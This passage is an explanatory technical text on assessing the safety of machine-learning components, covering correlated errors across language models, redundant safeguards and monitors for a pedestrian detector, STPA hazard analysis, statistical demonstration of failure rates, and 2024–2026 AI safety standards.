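The most direct evidence about separately trained models comes from language models, because many companies train them and anyone can give them the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The best single model was wrong on 16.4%, so even a perfect method of choosing among the 67 answers would have left almost a third of that model's errors.

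| Task | Models | Questions | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Science, free answers | Not the full 67 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |

The format made a large difference. When the same 79 science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each one correctly, probably because some of the many models guessed right. The counts are small, so the true rate for programming could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 17.6%.

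Chen shows that pairwise error correlations, which testers usually report, cannot determine how often a larger group of models fails together. For example, three models could each be wrong half the time, with every pair wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as independence predicts. The three are never all wrong together if the number of wrong models is always even, but they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions if that number is always odd. An engineer with three layers therefore needs to measure how often all three fail, not only how often each pair does.

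Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. When both models were wrong, more accurate models gave the same answer more often, even if they came from different companies. A safeguard that compares outputs misses these shared errors because it detects a problem only when the outputs differ.

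*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement: models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Different models can still make errors together because some questions are harder than others. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), language models tried to work out what their teammates in the card game Hanabi were thinking. Some teammates were harder to read than others, and a statistical model containing only this difficulty and each language model's accuracy predicted joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as if errors were independent. This is the variance in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Mixing different models removed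 the additional overlap in errors between copies of one model, but not the overlap caused by shared difficulty.

These figures come from examination questions, so they can't be used directly in a LOPA for a pedestrian detector, which processes images. But they show that having different suppliers is weak evidence that two models' errors are independent. To test independence, the team would have to run both detectors on the same labelled recordings and count the frames in which both miss a pedestrian.

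### Four safeguards against the same weakness

The table applies this to the 100,000 encounters in the low-sun example, with 900 misses in low sun and 99 elsewhere. The failure probabilities are invented. The monitor caught 90% of misses in the developers' tests but catches only 20% in low sun. The driver fails to correct 10% of misses on average, but 50% of those in low sun.

| Safeguard | Average failure probability | Misses left, by multiplication | Misses left, low sun included |
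|---|---|---|---|
| Second camera detector | 1% | 10 | 810 |
| Statistical monitor | 10% | 100 | 730 |
| Driver | 10% | 100 | 460 |
| Radar unaffected by light | 10% | 100 | 100 |

By simple multiplication, the second camera detector is the best choice in the table. It is actually the worst.

Cima and colleagues describe a monitor for unfamiliar images as a statistical test that can wrongly accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one, and want engineers to analyse it as carefully as the function it monitors. At ten frames a second, a monitor that rejects 1% of the frames that the detector gets right raises about 356 false alarms in an hour with a pedestrian in view, roughly as many as the detector's 360 misses. A less sensitive setting reduces the false alarms but catches fewer of the detector's misses.

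The monitor's average can mislead in the same way as the detector's. If developers test the monitor on images with artificial noise, rain and dirt, its 90% detection rate applies to those images. A team that wants to credit the monitor with reducing risk in low sun has to test it on the detector's misses in low sun.

### A simple system that blocks dangerous outputs

Braband and Schäbe propose a design whose safety does not depend on the statistics of the learned component. A conventional system, simple enough for an engineer to assess fully, checks every dangerous decision and blocks it if necessary. This system is fully responsible for safety and must meet the required safety integrity level by itself, so the learned component needs no share of the failure budget.

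The proposal also accounts for correlated errors, because the calculation gives the learned component no credit. The estimate holds however often the component is wrong, and in whatever pattern, as long as the conventional system meets its own limit under the conditions in which the component fails.

Finding a simple enough check is difficult. Cima and colleagues discuss an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if GPS and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, if a conventional vision program disagrees strongly with the network, or if the camera image looks unfamiliar. The developers did not trust the check for unfamiliar images enough to enforce safety with it. The position check is much easier to trust because it only compares the aircraft's position with a line on a map, without having to recognise anything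 in an image.

A missed pedestrian is a harder case, because a check can flag the decision to keep driving as dangerous only if it detects that someone is in the road. Cima and colleagues object for this reason to monitors as a general substitute for guarantees about the function itself. They argue that recognising an unsafe situation can be as complex as the monitored task, and at least as hard to certify. If so, engineers would probably, in their view, get a more reliable system by putting the extra complexity into the function.

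They add that the fallback may be the hardest part of the design. Braking to a standstill is simple, but a car stopped on a motorway or an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in more danger than before. Switching to the fallback can also cause unexpected behaviour. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures and would not help the detector find more pedestrians, so a car with a poor detector would keep stopping.

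The objection is convincing against a monitor that has to catch every fault, but less so against a check that covers one known condition. For example, the car could slow down whenever the sun is low and ahead, which it can work out without the camera. If this rule makes 99% of the 900 low-sun misses harmless, 9 remain, and the 99 misses from other conditions bring the total to 108. That is almost as good as the radar, although the rule does nothing about most encounters. Such a check protects only against conditions that someone has already found.

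### Human reviewers

People have different weaknesses from models, which makes them attractive as reviewers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A second person may therefore add more than a second model, but these figures compare people with people and models with models, so they do not measure how often a person overlooks a particular model's errors.

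A hospital can measure its doctors' detection rate by planting known errors in draft notes and counting how many the doctors correct. If they correct 80 of 100, the rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones and be about as rare, because people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare.

Comparing two reviewers' findings is a poor substitute for planting known errors. Suppose two doctors each find 40 errors, 32 of which both find, for 48 in total. If their misses are independent, each finds 80% of the errors, so there are an estimated 50 errors and both doctors missed only two. But the counts would be the same if another 20 errors were too subtle for either doctor to find. Eckhardt and Lee showed that independently developed programs tend to fail together on difficult inputs, and this also applies to reviewers.

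Replacing the doctor with another language model brings back shared errors. Kim and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

### Unsafe control actions

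System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way to find unsafe control commands without multiplying failure probabilities. Leveson, who had found the shared failures in the 1986 experiment, developed it because she thought accidents come from inadequate control of a system as well as from broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or system states, that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they work out how it could be unsafe and why a controller might still give it, then write constraints to prevent this.

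STPA suits learned components in one respect, because the analysis does not have to begin with a fault. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* examines a robot that supports patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Using STPA alongside SHARD, a relative of HAZOP, the team found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state rather than from failed components.

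One resulting constraint is that the robot may move only after the system has verified the patient's posture, everything is ready and the radiographer has approved. This is clearly sensible even without an error rate, but how well it works depends on the error rate of the posture check. The robot estimates posture with thermal sensors, and if that estimate is wrong, the robot could move when it should not.

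### A drone that avoids trees in the wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Its example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. One neural network turns the sensor readings directly into flight commands, so the analysts cannot examine perception and planning separately. Instead, they divide the mission into phases and study how the drone behaves in each. The table lists the unsafe control actions they identified for obstacle avoidance, with equivalents added for a car.

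| Type of unsafe action | Drone | Car with a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Does not avoid an obstacle | Does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Given when not needed | Makes an avoiding manoeuvre with nothing there | Brakes for an empty road |
| Wrong time | Starts to avoid the obstacle too late | Brakes too late |
| Wrong duration or strength | Does not turn hard enough | Releases the brakes too soon |

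The types of unsafe control action resemble HAZOP guidewords such as "no", "other than" and "late", but apply to commands rather than parameters such as flow. Senczyszyn and colleagues also assume the worst case, that an unsafe control action always leads to the hazard. For the car, this means assuming that neither the driver nor any other safeguard will prevent the hazard. The analyst therefore cannot overestimate the safeguards by ignoring low sun, and a rare combination of circumstances stays on the list even if its estimated probability is tiny.

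To find out why the drone acts unsafely, however, they went back to measuring how often it failed. It avoided a single tree in every test with no wind or a light breeze. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres a second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those it was trained in, with wind up to 4.5 metres a second. They planned to train it further in stronger winds and penalise it more for flying too close to obstacles.

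The wind limit is a good constraint because people can check it with a weather station, without understanding the neural network. The claim that the drone is safe within that limit is much weaker. All 20 flights in the calm tests with one tree were counted as successes, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%. The drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres in those tests, which the analysis had defined as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues counted the flights as successes because the drone did not crash.

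The worst-case assumption becomes a problem when nobody can eliminate the errors. "Does not brake for a pedestrian" is an unsafe control action whether the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 or one in a million. Both detectors violate the constraint "always brake for a pedestrian", and the analysis cannot record that the second misses pedestrians 10,000 times less often. If followed strictly, the analysis would allow the car to drive only where a miss could do no harm, perhaps at walking pace.

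In practice, analysts allow some unsafe actions and use judgement to decide how many. The drone failed to avoid the tree in 5% of tests at 4.5 metres a second, the highest wind speed that Senczyszyn and colleagues allow. They had not set an acceptable failure rate beforehand, so their choice of wind limit also implicitly set how often the drone may fail.

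## Setting an acceptable error rate and demonstrating it

Unlike the drone's analysts, a HAZOP team has to decide what failure rate is acceptable before it can complete a row such as "the detector misses more than 1% of visible pedestrians". It has to justify the 1%, and then collect enough test results to show that the detector's miss rate stays below it.

### Where a limit comes from

A team can base the acceptable error rate on human performance, a system already in use, or the amount of harm that society tolerates. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising basis for the safety targets of many learned systems. The targets studied for self-driving cars range from as safe as a human driver to 100 times safer, measured for example in deaths per mile.

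An average error rate can hide whether errors are scattered or happen together. Lohn points out that human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against the same failure across a whole fleet. If 1,000 drivers each miss one pedestrian in 100, their misses happen at different times and places, whereas 1,000 cars with the same weakness in low sun could all fail on the same clear winter morning. But testers can examine one of these identical cars in depth and apply the results to the rest, which they cannot do with drivers.

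Regulators often judge a new system by comparing it with an existing one. Dong and colleagues cite French railway law, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and the US practice of showing that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to one on the market. To compare two pedestrian detectors, a tester can run both on the same recordings and look only at the encounters where they disagree. Suppose they disagree in 40 encounters, with the old detector missing the pedestrian in 30 and the new one in the other 10. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about once in 900 comparisons. But both detectors could still be too dangerous, and the ten pedestrians that only the new one missed could all be children.

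A limit based on tolerable harm can start from the natural death rate of the group least likely to die. Under the principle of minimum endogenous mortality, a new system must not significantly raise that group's risk of death. The British principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) instead requires developers to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would take unreasonable cost and effort.

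ALARP does not set a maximum error rate, so the team also needs a fixed limit. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 might be the best that anyone can build at a reasonable cost and still be far too dangerous. Even if a car meets the limit, the developers should make it slow down in low sun if that would prevent more collisions with almost no drawback.

A limit on harm applies to the whole system, so the team has to work out the detector's share. The earlier formula, $F = D \times q \times s$, gives the number of collisions per hour from the number of encounters, the probability that the detector fails in one, and the probability that nothing else prevents the collision. Suppose the regulator tolerates one collision in 10 million hours, and the team reserves half of this for the detector. If a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 100 hours and the driver fails to brake one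 time in ten, then

$$q \le \frac{0.5 \times 10^{-7}}{0.01 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-5}$$

The detector may therefore fail in at most one encounter out of 20,000. The detector with the low-sun weakness fails in about one out of 100, which is 200 times the limit. A more attentive driver would allow a looser limit, but only if the driver brakes as reliably when the detector fails as in other encounters.

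### The rule of three

Suppose a detector fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who has seen no failures can calculate the value of $p$ at which such a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

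This value is the 95% upper confidence bound, which means that a detector with a higher true rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being lower.

Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Showing a rate below the limit of one in 20,000 takes about 60,000 such encounters, or six million hours of driving at one encounter per 100 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 250 days.

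Failures during the test increase the number of encounters required.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

A good detector is most likely to fail the shortest test. If its true failure rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. It has a 76% chance of passing the longer test, which allows at most ten failures in 17,000 encounters. The tester has to choose the test in advance. Extending a failed 3,000-encounter test until the detector passes raises the chance of approving a detector at the limit above 5%.

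A good overall result can also hide a high failure rate in a particular condition. If the sun is low in 1% of encounters, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. Thirty encounters without a failure show only that the failure rate in low sun is below about 10%. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 failure-free encounters in low sun, which would require a random sample of about 300,000.

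Testers can avoid most of this work by driving when the sun is low. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, similarly recommends making the share of rare, high-impact events in the test inputs proportional to their risk instead of their real frequency. The tester must then weight the results to recover the overall rate. If half the test encounters were in low sun, the weak detector would miss about 45% of the pedestrians in the test, but weighting low sun at 1% and other conditions at 99% gives the correct overall miss rate of 1%.

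Testing more conditions separately raises the chance that a detector passes at least one test by luck. If the detector is exactly at the limit in each of 20 conditions, that chance is 64%. To keep it to 5%, the tester needs about 6,000 clean encounters per condition instead of 3,000, or 120,000 in total. The results still cover only the conditions that someone has listed.

If developers retrain the detector, they have to start the count again. Developers of conventional software usually design each risk reduction so that testers can check it separately. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, separate checking is not possible when the risk reduction is extra training data, because those data can also affect the measures against other risks. For example, photographs added to improve detection in low sun could make the detector worse in rain.

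### Failure-free hours

For a function in continuous use, the tester counts hours instead of encounters. If failures occur at a constant average rate, $T$ hours without a failure give an upper bound on that rate of $3/T$ per hour. The table applies this to the highest failure rate that IEC 61508 allows at each safety integrity level (SIL).

| SIL | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 machines running continuously |
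|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 125 days |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34 years |

Braband and Schäbe quote 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure agrees with the table, but the SIL 1 figure is ten times what the limit requires and would be enough for SIL 2. They say this many hours are hard to accumulate in practice, and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

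Braband and Schäbe require machines to be similar and to operate in similar environments before their hours can be added together. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) explain in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that the IEC 61508 annex on estimating failure probabilities from previous use applies only to exactly the same software. Someone also has to notice the failures. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to step back onto the pavement, its log will show a failure-free hour.

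The definition of a failure also affects how demanding the testing is. Lohn calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to make fewer than one error in 1,000 hours, a rate that aviation standards accept only for low-risk systems. To demonstrate this accuracy, the classifier would have to process 108 million independent images without an error, and people would have to label them all. If only several misses in a row are dangerous, the tester can count such runs rather than single errors. The test would still take 3,000 hours, but the classifier could pass despite isolated errors.

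### Rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software whose failure could destroy an aircraft. The typical limit for such failures is one per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft.

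Butler and Finelli also rejected combining several less reliable programs. Two programs that each failed once in 100,000 hours would very rarely fail together if their failures were independent. But engineers would have to show that the failures were independent, and testing the pair for joint failures would take as long as testing a single program to the same limit.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian statistics. Take an assessor who initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then sees $T$ hours without a failure. For this assessor, the probability of no failure in the next $t$ hours is

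$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

After $T$ hours without a failure, the odds of another $T$ hours without one are therefore even. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of a further billion is about one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a strict development process and experience with similar programs, but thought it too weak to make up for the limited testing.

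These arguments do not rule out testing a learned component against a modest limit on its failure rate. A fleet can demonstrate a failure rate of one in 20,000 encounters, but not one in a billion. A designer therefore has good reason to set a loose limit for the learned component and assign the rest of the risk reduction to a mechanism that engineers can verify in other ways, such as a check of an aircraft's position against a map. Using a second learned detector as that mechanism does not avoid the problem, because someone would have to test how often the two detectors fail together.

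### Bounds from learning theory

One response is to calculate the error rate on new inputs from the error rate on the training data. Kaindl and Kramer propose using such a calculation, called a generalisation bound, in a system's hazard analysis. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it guarantees that

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + f(H, D, \delta)$$

Here $H$ is the set of all models that the training procedure could produce, and $D$ is the training data. The margin $f$ is needed because a procedure that can choose among many models may find one that fits the examples by luck. Developers would train the model, calculate the bound, and add data until the bound was low enough for the system's tolerable hazard rate.

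The simplest bound of this kind shows why the approach has trouble with large networks. If $H$ contains $|H|$ models and there are $n$ independent examples, the margin is

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin is about 3.3, or 330 percentage points, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images.

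If developers instead finish training and then test the network on a million new images, there is only one model to consider, so $\ln|H|$ is zero and the margin at 95% confidence is 0.12 percentage points.

Researchers have found better bounds, for example by measuring how far they can compress a network or change its parameters without harming its performance. But Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged in 2020 that a recent bound based on compression was still orders of magnitude above the measured error. The bound tended to rank models in the right order, so developers could use it to choose among them. A separate test is a much stronger way to show that a finished detector meets its limit, if enough labelled data are available.

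Generalisation bounds also assume that the training examples and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer want developers to add unusual cases when the bound is too high, and recognise that this can break the assumption. They also suggest borrowing the applicability domain from chemical risk assessment, where a model may make predictions only for inputs similar to its training examples. A detector with such a domain could give no output for inputs outside it, but the car would then need another way to avoid pedestrians.

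### Testing around each labelled image

Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each labelled image by also testing slightly altered versions of it. In common image datasets, images with different correct labels differ by much more than the small alterations used in robustness research, so a slightly altered image of a stop sign can keep its label without anyone checking it.

Their reliability assessment model divides the input space into small cells and combines the results as

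$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

where $\mathrm{Op}_i$ is the probability that an input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the share of inputs in that cell that the classifier gets wrong. They estimate the first from recorded inputs and the second by sampling within the cell. Images would give far too many cells, so another network first compresses each image to a few numbers, eight for the underwater vehicle, and the researchers test only a sample of small regions around the recorded images.

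The table shows the results for three sets of points in a square, including the Siemens challenge.

| Data | Error on ordinary test | Estimate from the model | Upper bound at 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the classifiers' robustness. But if the test points come from the operational profile, as the method assumes its data do, the ordinary test estimates $\lambda$ directly. The true error rate for the sparse data is then probably close to 8%, and the upper bound is about ten times too low. The bound is close to the estimate because it accounts for sampling uncertainty but not for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong.

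The gap probably arises because the method relies on the classifier's own majority answer in cells without labels. This works only if the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. Dong and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions.

Low sun is such a region. Suppose, to simplify, that all low-sun encounters formed one cell with no labels. The detector misses 90% of pedestrians in low sun, so the method would treat "no pedestrian" as the right answer and count the correct detections, the other 10%, as errors. It would estimate the overall error rate as 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%, when the true rate is 1%. People would have to label some low-sun images to correct this.

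The method is more convincing as a way to compare versions of a model. Dong and colleagues retrained a ground robot's traffic sign detector on deliberately altered images, which usually makes a model more robust. The detector's average precision, a measure of detection quality, fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. Their combined estimate indicated that a loss this large could make the detector less reliable overall, which a robustness test alone would not have shown.

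### Prior confidence and the worst case

Assessors can also reduce testing by using what they already know about a component. A Bayesian assessor normally has to say how plausible every possible failure rate is, and an optimistic choice can make the result look too good. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, instead apply conservative Bayesian inference to neural networks. The assessor makes only a partial claim, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000. The method then uses the least favourable of all the beliefs compatible with this claim.

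Suppose the assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to show that it is at most a higher limit $p^*$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in meeting the limit is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p^*)^n}$$

In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly $\varepsilon$ if the assessor's claim is right and just above $p^*$ if it is wrong. Among unacceptable components, one just over the limit is the most likely to pass by luck.

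For a limit of one in 1,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000, the formula gives the following numbers of trials.

| Prior confidence | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the component is acceptable needs far fewer trials than the 3,000 from the rule of three, but one who starts out 50% sure needs slightly more. The Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular component, so it is not quite the same as the 95% confidence level in the rule of three.

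The saving therefore depends on how the assessor justifies the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues look for evidence to support it in each stage of development. They divide the error rate into a part that no classifier could avoid, for example because people disagree about the label, a part due to the design of the network, and a part due to its training. Good development work should bring the last two close to zero, and formal proofs of robustness can provide some of the evidence that it has. But a proof that the detector's answers are stable around its training images would provide little evidence about how it performs in low sun if few of those images were taken in low sun.

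A single failure during the test can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. If the assessor has made no other claim, the least favourable belief is that a good component never fails, and under that belief one failure shows that the component is not good. The assessor can keep the confidence above zero by also claiming that the failure probability is at least some small value, such as one in a million. This second claim is easy to defend for a learned component that everyone expects to make errors.

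The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and that the operational profile stays the same. Zhao and colleagues describe both assumptions as open problems. They expect dependence between trials to have a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, but want more research. A tester can reduce the dependence by counting whole encounters instead of frames, although encounters on the same sunny morning still share the same light.

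### Standards and regulation in 2026

ISO published the first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

Aviation rules are at the proposal stage. EASA, the European aviation regulator, already had a guidance document on machine learning that assists or works with people, and in November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety, which in effect means comparing new systems with existing ones. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal as a generic framework, with a second planned for 2026 to apply it to the different areas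 of aviation. Engineers from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have also been drafting ARP6983, a process standard for machine learning in aircraft, in a joint working group that EASA lists among its partners.

The most general document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but a successor, TS 22440, will add them. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

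TR 5469 does not set an acceptable error rate. In the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, developers choose their own criteria, which may include limits on uncertainty, and argue that these fit a general principle such as ALARP or minimum endogenous mortality. The text rules out a "hard upper bound for error rate" and offers instead a statistical confidence interval, which holds only if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. It also warns that a single measure such as accuracy can obscure safety problems.

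Its advice on test data starts from the hazard analysis. Developers should check that the data include every safety-relevant scenario, cover reasonable variations of each, are large and diverse enough, and give stable results when inputs vary in expected ways. For a HAZOP row about low sun, this would mean collecting encounters with the sun at different heights and with pedestrians of different sizes and clothing, then checking that small changes in the image do not change the component's output. The figure of 3,000 encounters is only a sample size, and a tester could reach it by filming the same few people on the same street.
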